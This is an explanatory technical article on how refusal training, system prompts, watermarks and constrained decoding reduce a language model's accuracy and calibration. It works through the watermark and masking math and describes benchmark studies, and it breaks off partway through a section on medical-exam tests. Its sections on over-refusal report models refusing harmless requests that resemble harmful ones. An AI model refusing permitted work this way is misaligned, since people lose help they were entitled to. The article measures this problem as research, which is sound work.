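# What Watermarks, Safety Prompts, Refusal Training, Filters and Decoding Constraints Cost a Language Model in Capability and Calibration

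## How deployment measures change a model's output

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue, one small piece at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run on these models. Developers rarely release a model exactly as it comes out of its main training. They train it further to refuse dangerous requests, put standing instructions in front of every conversation, screen the replies for forbidden content, mark the text so that software can later recognise its origin, or force the output into a format that another program can read. Deployment interventions are measures like these, which developers add for release and which change the outputs users receive.

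Each of these measures serves a purpose, but it works by replacing text that users would otherwise have received, and the replacement can be worse. For example, the model may get a sum wrong or refuse a harmless question. The figures that developers usually publish show only some of these losses. How they arise depends on where the measure acts between prompt and reply.

### From a prompt to a reply

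Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, which form the next-token distribution. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the next distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The process repeats until the software draws a special end-of-response token.

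So the same prompt can produce different replies, and one badly chosen token can make the rest of a reply worse, because every later token depends on it. The frequency of bad choices depends partly on the temperature, a number by which the software divides the scores before the softmax. In the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, which uses the same four tokens, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

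The shape of the distribution also varies from one position to the next. After "On Sunday we went to the", dozens of tokens would fit, so a measure that disturbs the draw is mostly harmless. After "457 + 3 =", only one token is correct, and the same measure can make the answer wrong. Text in which the next token is nearly determined is called low-entropy text, and it is common in code, arithmetic and drug names.

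### Where each measure acts

Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers a network learns during training. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. In one example from Jurafsky and Martin, the response to a request for another person's social security number is an apology and a short explanation. In preference alignment, the training data contain two replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen one. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the change can also affect its responses to harmless requests. No one can switch the training off afterwards, so measuring its effect requires a copy of the model from before the training.

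A system prompt changes the model's input but not its weights. The software places this text before the user's message without showing it to the user, and for Anthropic's Claude it runs to thousands of tokens. Every token of the reply depends on the whole prompt, including any instruction about weapons, even when the user asks for a cake recipe.

Watermarks and constrained decoding act after the model computes its next-token distribution and before the software chooses a token. Watermarking software computes pseudorandom numbers from a secret key and the last few tokens. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) describes the two main ways of using these numbers. The first raises the scores of a set of tokens that depends on the key. This is distortionary, meaning that it shifts the next-token distribution even on average over all keys. The second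 uses the pseudorandom numbers in place of the random draw, and is distortion-free in the sense that the average over keys equals the original distribution. With either method, anyone with the key can later test a text for the watermark. In constrained decoding, the software blocks every token that would break a required format, such as JSON, and draws from the rest at each step. For example, if a grammar allowed only "the" or "your" after "So long and thanks for", the software could not choose "all", the most likely token.

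An output filter acts last. It is a separate program, usually a classifier, that runs on the finished reply or on the text as it streams to the user, and withholds the reply or cuts it short. It doesn't change the model's own distribution. To the user, a filter's block can look like a refusal by the model, which makes it harder to tell which measure caused a loss in capability or calibration. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment on whether earlier turns in a conversation change refusals, logs blocks by a provider's classifier separately because nothing the user adds to the conversation can change them.

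For every one of these measures there is a change the developer wants and a change that merely comes along with it.

| Measure | Acts on | Intended change | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights | A harmful request meets a refusal | Worse reasoning on an unrelated problem |
| System prompt | Input | Replies keep to the product's role and limits | Refusal of a request that shares words with a forbidden one |
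| Watermark | Sampling | A detector can recognise the text | A wrong token where only one was right |
| Constrained decoding | Sampling | Another program can read the output | No room for the working that the answer needed |
| Output filter | Finished or streaming text | Harmful text does not reach the user | A harmless reply stops halfway |

If refusals rise by a tenth after a new round of training, the model may be refusing more requests that it should refuse or more that it should answer. Distinguishing the two requires examining the requests, not just counting refusals.

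### Capability, calibration and over-refusal

A capability cost is a loss of performance on tasks that the measure was not meant to affect, such as mathematics, programming or factual questions. Researchers usually report it as a drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). A fall from 80% to 77% is a drop of three points.

Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7. Calibration is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models can both be right 90% of the time while only one of them attaches low confidence to its errors. Researchers can take the confidence from the token probabilities, from a figure stated in the reply ("I am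 80% sure") or from behaviour such as hedging. These signals can disagree, and users normally see only the text, so a claim that a deployment measure harms calibration is hard to interpret without knowing which signal the researchers used. Summary scores such as the expected calibration error reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy to one number.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), one of two benchmarks that recur throughout the research on over-refusal, contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways in which a safe question can look unsafe. Some use a word with a double meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others involve a figure of speech, a video game or the private details of a fictional character. The benchmark also includes 200 unsafe questions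 that differ from the safe ones by small edits, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. Without these, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score. Annotators sorted replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, a mixture of the two. They counted any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if it was inaccurate, so XSTest measures whether a model answers but not how well.

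*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts written by a model instead of by hand, which allows for a much larger set. One model wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each into five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The resulting benchmark has 80,000 prompts, plus 600 toxic ones that serve the same purpose as the contrasts in XSTest. Most later work uses a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts, each of which at least three leading models of the time had refused. This selection makes the subset sensitive to changes between models, but a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet a refusal.

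XSTest and OR-Bench both have flaws. *DDOR* (2026), a paper on automated testing for over-refusal, found a plain request for help with disguising illicit funds among OR-Bench's hard prompts, so a model that correctly refuses it is penalized. The older suites are also nearly saturated, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, because current models refuse few of their safe prompts. This is less of a problem here, since a benchmark with a baseline near zero can still show that a measure increases refusals. The disagreement between the two benchmarks is more serious. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of refusals across many models, reports that several models had much higher refusal rates on XSTest than on OR-Bench, so a good result on one is no evidence of a good result on the other.

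A safety score needs to be reported with a benchmark for over-refusal, because a model can produce less harmful output simply by refusing more requests of every kind. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a study of how safety training persists, uses XSTest for this reason.

### How a cost stays hidden

A loss is hidden when the metric people usually report does not show it. Suppose a medical assistant answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly both before and after its developer adds a watermark, but with the watermark it gets 40 more general-knowledge questions right and 40 fewer dose calculations. Its accuracy is unchanged, but it is now a worse tool for a nurse who uses it only for doses. If the test had contained no dose questions, its results would not have shown the loss even when broken down by topic.

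Compressed models store their weights at lower precision to save memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of these models, uses the term "flips" for answers that change between right and wrong in this way. In an extreme case from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), 17.17% of the answers on a 198-question test went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right, so the reported change in accuracy was zero.

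Perplexity, the other figure that often accompanies a claim of unchanged quality, hides costs in a different way. It expresses how predictable a text is to a model. One takes the probability that the model gives to each token actually present, averages the logarithms, reverses the sign and exponentiates:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Lower perplexity means that a text is more predictable to the model scoring it. If a model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Studies of watermarks often score the watermarked text with a second model and treat a small rise in perplexity as a small loss of quality.

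Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a reply, so it can hide a serious error in one of them. In a 200-token reply, replacing a digit that had a probability of 0.99 with one that had 0.01 makes the answer wrong but raises perplexity by only about 2%, if the other probabilities stay the same. Perplexity can even fall when the output gets worse. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested ways of making models cheaper to run and found a reply that had collapsed into repetition. Its perplexity was 1.151, against 1.239 for the normal reply, because repetition is easy to predict.

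### Comparing a model with itself

In the basic experiment, researchers run one model on the same set of prompts with and without the measure, then compare the results question by question. Röttger and colleagues did this by testing Meta's Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt.

Testing a model with and without a deployment measure on the same prompts makes a real difference easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to two students, one who scored 50% on this year's exam and one who scored 60% on last year's. Last year's questions may have been easier, so the ten-point gap would mean more if both had taken the same exam. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that the variance of the difference shrinks as the two sets of scores become more correlated. The scores of a model and a lightly altered version of it should correlate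 well. Wang works through the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, for models that solve about half of them. Without pairing the scores by question, a difference has to reach about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. A real drop of five points would therefore probably go undetected without both pairing and averaging.

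Random sampling can distort even a paired comparison, because two runs differ even when the measure is off in both. Kaplan ran an unmodified model twice on 40 hard problems at a temperature of 0.7, and it reached the same outcome on only 31. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, warns that a model can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two rival models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise, and a second run without the measure shows how large it is. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead, since this alters the behaviour under test and can widen the spread between questions. It would also make the experiment impossible for some watermarks, which work by replacing the random draw that a temperature of zero removes.

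The prompt can change along with the measure. A developer who switches on constrained decoding usually also adds a description of the format to the prompt, so a lower score may come from the description rather than the constraint. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs a third condition with the description but not the constraint. A safety prompt raises a similar problem because it adds length as well as instructions, so a neutral text of equal length is a fairer baseline than no text.

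Parsing can also bias the results. On mathematics tests, a script typically searches the reply for a final answer, in Kaplan's case on a line that begins "Final answer:". If a measure changes the wording so that the script finds nothing, a correct solution counts as an error, and the test shows a loss of capability that did not occur. The bias can favour the measure too, since a forced format guarantees that the script finds something, while free-form replies lose points for their formatting. Researchers can guard against this by counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

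Because free text has no answer key, researchers often use a second language model as a judge, which rates each reply given the prompt and a scoring guide. For detecting refusals, this mostly works better than searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help". *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o so that a polite explanation that redirects the user still counts as a refusal, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the OR-Bench classifier, which has a category for indirect refusals. Judges are less reliable when rating harm. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two judges' ratings correlated at 0.990 on over-refusal but at 0.356 on whether borderline replies complied with a harmful request.

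A judge can also be consistent but biased. For instance, it might mark down terse replies whatever their content, which would penalise any measure that shortens replies. Kaplan proposes several checks, and writes that they carry over to watermarks, safety filters and changed system prompts. Rating two unmodified runs against each other should give a difference of zero. Comparing an unmodified run with one that uses the watermark's code at zero strength should too, and any difference would suggest a fault in the software. Neither check would catch the bias against terse replies, because the replies being compared don't differ systematically in length. Catching it requires problems with known answers, a judge from another model family, or people reading a sample.

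A failure to find a significant difference may only mean that the test was small. As a last precaution, Kaplan fixed in advance the smallest loss worth caring about, 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and called two conditions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within that margin. Precision of about 0.11 points either way took 220 prompts. Precision of 0.05 would take about 1,100, and a separate verdict for each subject or language would take even more.

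## What can be proved about watermarks and constrained decoding

Some effects of watermarks and constrained decoding on capability and calibration can be proved mathematically, without testing any prompts. Both methods change the next-token distribution by a short rule, so one can calculate what the rule does to a probability of 0.90, or prove that it can never have a particular effect. Refusal training can't be analyzed this way because its effects depend on changes to billions of weights. Each proof holds only under its assumptions, which real products do not always meet.

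### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known distortionary watermark, which later papers often call KGW. For each new token, the software takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the text so far to get a score for every token.
2. Hash the previous token, which means turning it into a number by a fixed recipe, and seed a random number generator with the result.
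3. Use the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. Add a constant δ to the score of every green token.
5. Apply the softmax and draw the next token.

Anyone who knows the recipe can rebuild the lists from the text, without the model or the prompt, and count the green tokens. In T tokens of ordinary text, about γT are green by chance. The z-score expresses the excess in standard deviations:

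z = (green tokens − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

In one example from the paper, 28 of 36 tokens are green where chance would give 9, an excess of more than seven standard deviations. A detector that flags only texts more than four standard deviations above chance wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 ordinary texts.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a harsher version, in which the software never draws a red token. If "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model cannot write the name. The constant δ is meant to avoid this. It has a large effect where many tokens are about equally likely, and they argue that it has little effect where one token is nearly certain.

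How certain a token has to be is easy to calculate. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.90 and is red, while a wrong one has 0.10 and is green. Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^δ, which is about 7.39 for δ = 2. The correct token's new probability is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 7.39) ≈ 0.55

so the chance of an error rises from 10% to 45%. A correct token that starts at 0.99 falls to 0.93, and one that starts at 0.999 falls only to 0.993. Sampling matters here. At a temperature of zero the software would still pick the correct token in the first case, since 0.55 beats 0.45, and a single green rival could overtake it only if it had started below 0.88.

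If the correct token is green and its rival red, its probability instead rises from 0.90 to 0.985, and if both are on the same list nothing changes. With lists of equal size, the average over all cases is 0.83. The watermark is distortionary because this average differs from 0.90. Small shortfalls also accumulate over a long answer. If each correct digit of a twenty-digit number has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival has the rest, the model gets the whole number right 82% of the time without the watermark. With the watermark and a fresh pair of lists for each digit, this falls to 63%.

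Low-entropy text is a problem for the detector as well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens, and the bound shrinks with a quantity they call spike entropy:

S(p, z) = Σ pₖ / (1 + z·pₖ)

Here z is a constant that depends on γ and δ, not the detector's score, and S is smallest when one token has all the probability. For 200-token continuations of news text, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the lower bound was 142 green tokens, and the actual average was 159.5. The threshold was passed by 98.4% of the texts. Most of those that failed were low-entropy passages, typically ones the model had memorised. A developer who wants to mark code or arithmetic reliably therefore needs longer texts or a larger δ, but a larger δ does the most harm in low-entropy text.

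*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proves that a watermark with one fixed green list stays close to the original model in every Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. This guarantee still allows large changes to individual probabilities. One Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any probability grows, and adding δ to the green tokens' scores keeps that logarithm below δ. For δ = 2, a probability can grow by a factor of up to about 7.39. In the example above, the wrong token's probability grew by a factor of 4.5, well within that limit.

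### Watermarks that replace the random draw

A different approach leaves the distribution alone and changes only the source of randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked it out while on leave at OpenAI, and Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* described it publicly in 2022. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, which presents a watermark from Meta that builds on this scheme, give the rule in full. A pseudorandom function takes the secret key and the last few tokens and assigns every token v in the vocabulary a number R_v between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

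R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the token's probability. The exponent favours likely tokens. If the correct token has a probability of 0.90 and happens to get R = 0.5, its value is 0.46, and a rival with a probability of 0.10 needs an R above 0.926 to beat it.

Averaged over all keys, each token is chosen with exactly its original probability. If R is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln R is distributed like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. Dividing by p_v gives the waiting time for an event with rate p_v, and the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v) is the one whose event comes first. Each event comes first with probability proportional to its rate, and the rates add up to one, so token v is chosen with probability p_v. Adding Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities and taking the largest gives the same choice, so the method is known as the Gumbel scheme.

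To detect the mark, the software recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). In ordinary text each term averages 1. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have a high R, and the expected total exceeds the number of tokens by at least 0.64 times the entropy of the text. A token that was certain to be chosen adds nothing to this expected excess. Aaronson makes this point in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a post about the mark that Anthropic now puts in Claude's text, in reply to a commenter who joked that a watermark would turn "2+2=4" into "2+2=5". There is almost no entropy after "2+2=", so the watermark has almost no effect on the next token.

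Google's SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), chooses each token by a knockout tournament instead. It draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed. The key and the last four tokens seed m pseudorandom functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The candidates meet in random pairs, and the one with the higher value under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The winners meet again under the second function, and so on until one token is left. The detector averages these values over the text, and the average is about one half for ordinary text and higher for marked text. The paper generally uses 30 rounds, which would require over a billion candidates for every token, so practical software calculates the result for the whole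 vocabulary at once.

The number of candidates in each match matters. The table compares how a single round and the green list affect a correct token with a probability of 0.90 when one wrong token has the other 0.10. Neither token has an advantage in half of all cases, and each of the other two columns accounts for a quarter.

| Method | Wrong token favoured | Neither favoured | Correct token favoured | Average |
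|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.83 |
| Tournament, two per match | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Tournament, three per match | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.88 |

With two candidates per match, a correct token at a disadvantage wins only if both candidates are copies of it, which happens with probability 0.90² = 0.81. With an advantage, it loses only if both are copies of the rival, which happens with probability 0.01. The loss and the gain cancel exactly. With three candidates per match they don't cancel, so the watermark becomes distortionary. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for developers who want a stronger mark and will accept some loss of quality.

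The Gumbel scheme and the two-per-match tournament preserve the distribution that remains after the developer's temperature setting and any removal of unlikely tokens. If that distribution gives a 10% probability to a wrong answer, the watermarked model also gives that answer 10% of the time.

### Why the guarantee is an average over keys

"Distortion-free" has several meanings, which Dathathri and colleagues arrange by strength. The weakest is single-token non-distortion. Given any text so far, the probability of each next token, averaged over the random seeds, equals the model's own. Single-sequence non-distortion requires the same of a whole reply:

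average over keys k of P_marked(reply | prompt, k) = P_model(reply | prompt)

Stronger versions extend this to several replies taken together.

For one key and one context, the Gumbel scheme always picks the same token from the same distribution. A provider does not pick a new key for every token, but the function combines the key with the last few tokens, so each new context works like a new key. The averaging over keys therefore happens across contexts. Over a reply with 500 different contexts, unlikely tokens turn up about as often as they would have without the watermark.

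This no longer holds when a context repeats. Suppose a model writes out ten imaginary coin tosses, each on a line that starts "The coin landed on", and assigns heads and tails equal probability every time. If the Gumbel scheme computes R from the last four tokens, the values of R are the same on every line, so the reply contains either ten heads or ten tails. Over all keys, any given toss still comes up heads half the time, so the single-token guarantee holds. But the unmarked model would write ten heads in only one of 1,024 replies, while the watermarked model does so for half of all keys. Reusing the same values of R can also trap a model in a loop of repeated phrases.

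Repeated context masking fixes this within a reply. The software keeps a list of contexts already used for the watermark, and when one recurs, it draws the next token without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues prove that this gives single-sequence non-distortion, the level they chose for Gemini. Masking also loses some of the watermark signal. Sander and colleagues leave it out of their main tests because repeated runs of three or more tokens are rare in practice. TextSeal instead switches randomly between two secret keys, so a repeated context does not always lead to the same token. A developer's claim that a watermark is distortion-free therefore means little unless the developer specifies the level of non-distortion.

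### The key-collision theorem

In its usual configuration, SynthID-Text keeps its list of used contexts for only one reply. When someone sends the same prompt again, the list starts empty, so the software reuses seeds when the same contexts recur. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this a key collision in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*. They prove that no watermark can preserve the joint distribution of an arbitrary number of replies if keys collide.

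A watermark can match the original model on each single reply and still change the joint distribution of two replies to the same prompt. Let f(k) be the probability that a reply starts with a certain token under key k, and let p be its average over keys, which matches the original model. If both replies use the same key, the probability that both start with this token is the average of f(k)². For two replies from the original model, it is p². The difference is the variance of f(k), which is zero only if f(k) is the same for every key, in which case the token carries no detectable watermark.

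How far a single key shifts the distribution from the original depends on the scheme. For the Gumbel scheme, Wu and colleagues calculate an average distance of 1 − Σp². If two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the distance is 0.18, which is also how often two replies from the original model would start with different tokens. With the watermark and a single key, two replies to the same prompt always start with the same token, so the scheme reduces variety, but it does not raise the error rate. The distance rises to 0.90 when ten tokens are equally likely. This distortion is therefore largest where many continuations are acceptable, whereas the green list does most harm where only one is.

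Wu and colleagues also propose a watermark with an adjustable setting, β. Raising β makes the output more varied but the watermark harder to detect, and at β = 0.5 the watermark has no effect. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector identified 94.7% of marked texts at β = 0 and 40.7% at β = 0.3.

The theorem matters to people who regenerate a reply hoping for a better one, or who ask a question many times and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. It does not imply that a watermarked model is less accurate. For a single query, single-sequence non-distortion guarantees that the chance of a correct reply, averaged over keys, is exactly the same as without the watermark.

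It is less clear whether keys have to collide. A provider could use a new secret key for every reply, but Wu and colleagues point out that the detector would then have to try every key. If each key wrongly flags 1% of ordinary texts, checking a hundred keys at the same threshold wrongly flags 63%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more of the shorter watermarked texts, so the objection is practical. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem might not apply to a scheme with unlimited keys.

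Some cryptographers have aimed for this stronger standard. Aaronson credits Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir with a scheme whose output is cryptographically indistinguishable from unmarked text. In principle, software can draw the opening of each reply with true randomness and use it as part of the seed, so that two replies almost never share a seed. The opening then carries no mark, and a reply with little entropy may never supply enough randomness for the marking to start. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* by Mazor, Morgan and Pass examines whether such a mark is possible in low-entropy text.

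### What a format constraint does to the distribution

Constrained decoding raises a similar question, because it too changes the draw and not the model. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, compare what the software does with what it would ideally do. Let P be the model's distribution, s the text so far and x a possible next token. The usual method, masking, gives x the probability

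mask(x | s) = P(x | s) / (sum of P over all permitted tokens)

if some valid output starts with s followed by x, and zero otherwise. The ideal is the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the valid ones:

ideal(output) = P(output) / (sum of P over all valid outputs)

The ideal keeps every proportion. If one valid output was ten times as likely as another before the constraint, it still is afterwards. To get there one token at a time, the software would have to weight each token by the probability that the model, left to itself, would go on to finish a valid output. Park and colleagues call this probability expected future grammaticality, or c:

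ideal(x | s) ∝ P(x | s) · c(s, x)

Masking amounts to setting c to 1 whenever it is above zero, so a token that leads to a valid output once in a million times counts as much as one that nearly always does. Calculating c exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, which is not feasible for a neural network.

Suppose a database field for the year a bridge opened accepts either a year or the words "No record". The correct year is 1932. The model starts its answer with "No" with probability 0.6 and "19" with probability 0.4. After "No", it writes "No record" with probability 0.01 and otherwise writes something like "No one is certain, but probably 1932", which the field does not accept. After "19", it writes only "1932" with probability 0.9 and otherwise adds a comment that makes the entry invalid.

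| Output | Unconstrained | Masking | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No record" | 0.6% | 60% | 1.6% |
| "1932" | 36% | 40% | 98.4% |
| Invalid | 63.4% | 0% | 0% |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid entry, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. After the software draws "No", the mask permits only "record", so an answer the model would have given 6 times in 1,000 becomes its most common one. Under the ideal distribution, "1932" has a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.006), or about 98%.

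Park and colleagues found such a trap with a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a binary string that ends with a 1, and about 90% of its strings did. Then they imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string that starts with a 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended with a 1, because after a first digit of 0 the grammar allowed only 00000. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyze the same grammar for a hypothetical model in which 0 and 1 are always equally likely. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

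The simplest way to get the ideal distribution is rejection sampling, in which the software draws complete outputs until one is valid. In the bridge example this takes 2.7 attempts on average, but with a strict grammar and a long output it may take millions. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) gives this inefficiency as the reason constrained decoding was developed. Park and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts with masking and uses each output to correct later attempts. Once it has drawn "No record", it lowers the weight of "No" from 0.6 to 0.006, because only 0.01 of the probability after "No" was on valid continuations. The next attempt starts with "19" about 98.5% of the time.

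Özgü and colleagues avoid the repeated attempts by estimating c in advance. For each grammar, they collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs and train a small model to predict, from the parser's current state and a candidate token, whether the finished output will be valid. Averaged over their test grammars, their method reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal to between a fifth and a quarter of its value with masking. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while sampling methods like Park's took up to 20 times as long.

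The ideal distribution preserves the model's preferences whether or not they are right, so a less distorted output can be less accurate. If the archive really had no record of the bridge, masking would give the correct entry 60% of the time and the ideal distribution 1.6% of the time.

### Why masking cannot make a permitted answer less likely

The bridge example also shows why masking can distort a distribution without reducing accuracy. The probability of "1932" rose from 36% to 40%, though this was still far short of the ideal. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer when the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same.

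At each step t, let Z_t be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by Z_t. For a complete permitted answer Y, the divisions multiply:

P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Each Z_t is at most 1, so their product is too, and dividing P(Y) by it gives at least P(Y). The result is strictly greater than P(Y) if the mask removes any token with positive probability at any step. A mask that carries information about the answer, such as that a month lies between 1 and 12, removes more wrong tokens and so helps more.

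The same formula explains the distortion, because the product differs between answers. For "1932" it is 1 × 0.9, so masking multiplies the answer's probability by 1.11. For "No record" it is 1 × 0.01, so masking multiplies the probability by 100. The ideal distribution divides both probabilities by 0.366. Masking makes every permitted answer more likely, but it raises some probabilities far more than others, and the answers it favors need not be correct.

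The result also holds at temperature zero. If always taking the most likely token gives a correct, permitted answer without the mask, then the mask permits every token in that answer and doesn't change it.

### Where the assumptions fail

Nguyen and colleagues assume that an answer is correct only if it also has the required form, so in the bridge example "No one is certain, but probably 1932" counts as wrong. A human reader would accept that answer, and by that reader's standard the unconstrained model is right about 99% of the time and the masked model 40%. Park's experiment with Mixtral looks like a counterexample to the proof because it also ignored form when scoring. The 90% included strings of every length, most of which the grammar would have rejected. Comparing masking with a single unconstrained attempt also favours masking, since a developer who can retry until the entry is valid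 gets "1932" 98% of the time.

The proof also assumes that some permitted token has a positive probability at every step. Software can violate this assumption by discarding unlikely tokens before it applies the mask, since these may include every permitted token.

A more serious failure occurs when the constraint excludes correct answers. This is unlikely with a simple format whose answer field accepts any value, but programming languages are harder to describe completely. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that checks the types in TypeScript programs as a model writes them. The tool does not support several legal features of the language, including calls to functions defined later in the program. When the model is about to write such a call, the tool blocks it and pushes the model towards code to which it assigns low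 probability. The output often degenerates until it reaches the time or length limit.

At a temperature of 0.1, the best of six models solved 82.3% of the problems on one programming test without the tool and 72.3% with it. In later experiments, Biagiola and colleagues varied how much of the language the constraint covered. Incomplete constraints reduced the number of correct programs by up to 97% compared with a complete one. When the constraint was complete, masking outperformed unconstrained generation by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and as much as 54% for one with 2 billion. This is consistent with the proof, which gives no guarantee for correct programs that the mask forbids.

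The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, and this is the assumption most likely to fail in ordinary products. A constraint usually comes with a description of the format, which changes P before any mask applies. The constraint may also cover the reasoning. If the format has room only for a final number, the model has to answer without first writing out its working, and the proof does not compare answers with and without that working. Nguyen and colleagues treat constraints on reasoning separately. A constraint that excludes every line of reasoning that leads to the right answer reduces accuracy to zero, and one that permits only those lines raises it to 100%. Most constraints remove some good reasoning and some bad, so they can raise or lower accuracy.

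## Paired tests of watermarked and unwatermarked text

The proofs describe a watermark's effect on one token, or on an average over secret keys. Researchers test the same model with and without the watermark to measure its effect on whole answers. Two university groups found damage that ordinary quality measures mostly miss, while Meta found no loss from its own watermark. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the strength of the watermarks and the number of keys tested.

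### Medical answers

Rieff, Staab and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), with five schemes and 18 open-weight models. Eleven of the models read only text and answered 2,000 questions from the US medical licensing exams. The other seven also read images and answered 2,000 harder questions about scans, tissue slides and diagrams. Every model ran at a temperature of 0.7 and explained its reasoning before choosing a letter. The schemes were the green list, the Gumbel scheme, SynthID's tournament, DipMark and PPL. DipMark is a distortion-free relative of the green list. PPL, which some of the same researchers designed, favours marked tokens as long as perplexity rises by no more than a set amount.

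For most combinations of model and scheme, accuracy with the watermark stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the unwatermarked model. The table gives the results for SynthID on the text questions. "Detected" is the share of watermarked answers that the detector flagged at a false positive rate of 1%. The last two columns use the strongest setting reported for each model.

| Model | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, two per match | Detected | Accuracy, strongest setting | Detected |
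|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.2% | 69.5% | 91.1% | 68.8% | 100.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.5% | 81.2% | 48.4% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.0% | 89.8% | 38.3% | 90.3% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 71.7% | 85.9% | 48.4% | 100.0% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 73.8% | 75.9% | 22.9% | 59.2% | 93.3% |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6% | 87.0% | 67.4% | 63.1% | 99.2% |

With two candidates per match, the distortion-free setting, accuracy changed by about two points at most, and gains were as common as losses. Larger matches made the watermark easier to detect, but three of the six models then lost between 14 and 25 points. Model size doesn't explain which models lost accuracy, because Llama-3.1-70B held steady while two medical models of the same size got worse. The exact losses are uncertain. A separate audit of reasoning quality by Rieff and colleagues reports a loss of only 2.0 points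 for Llama-3.1-8B under SynthID.

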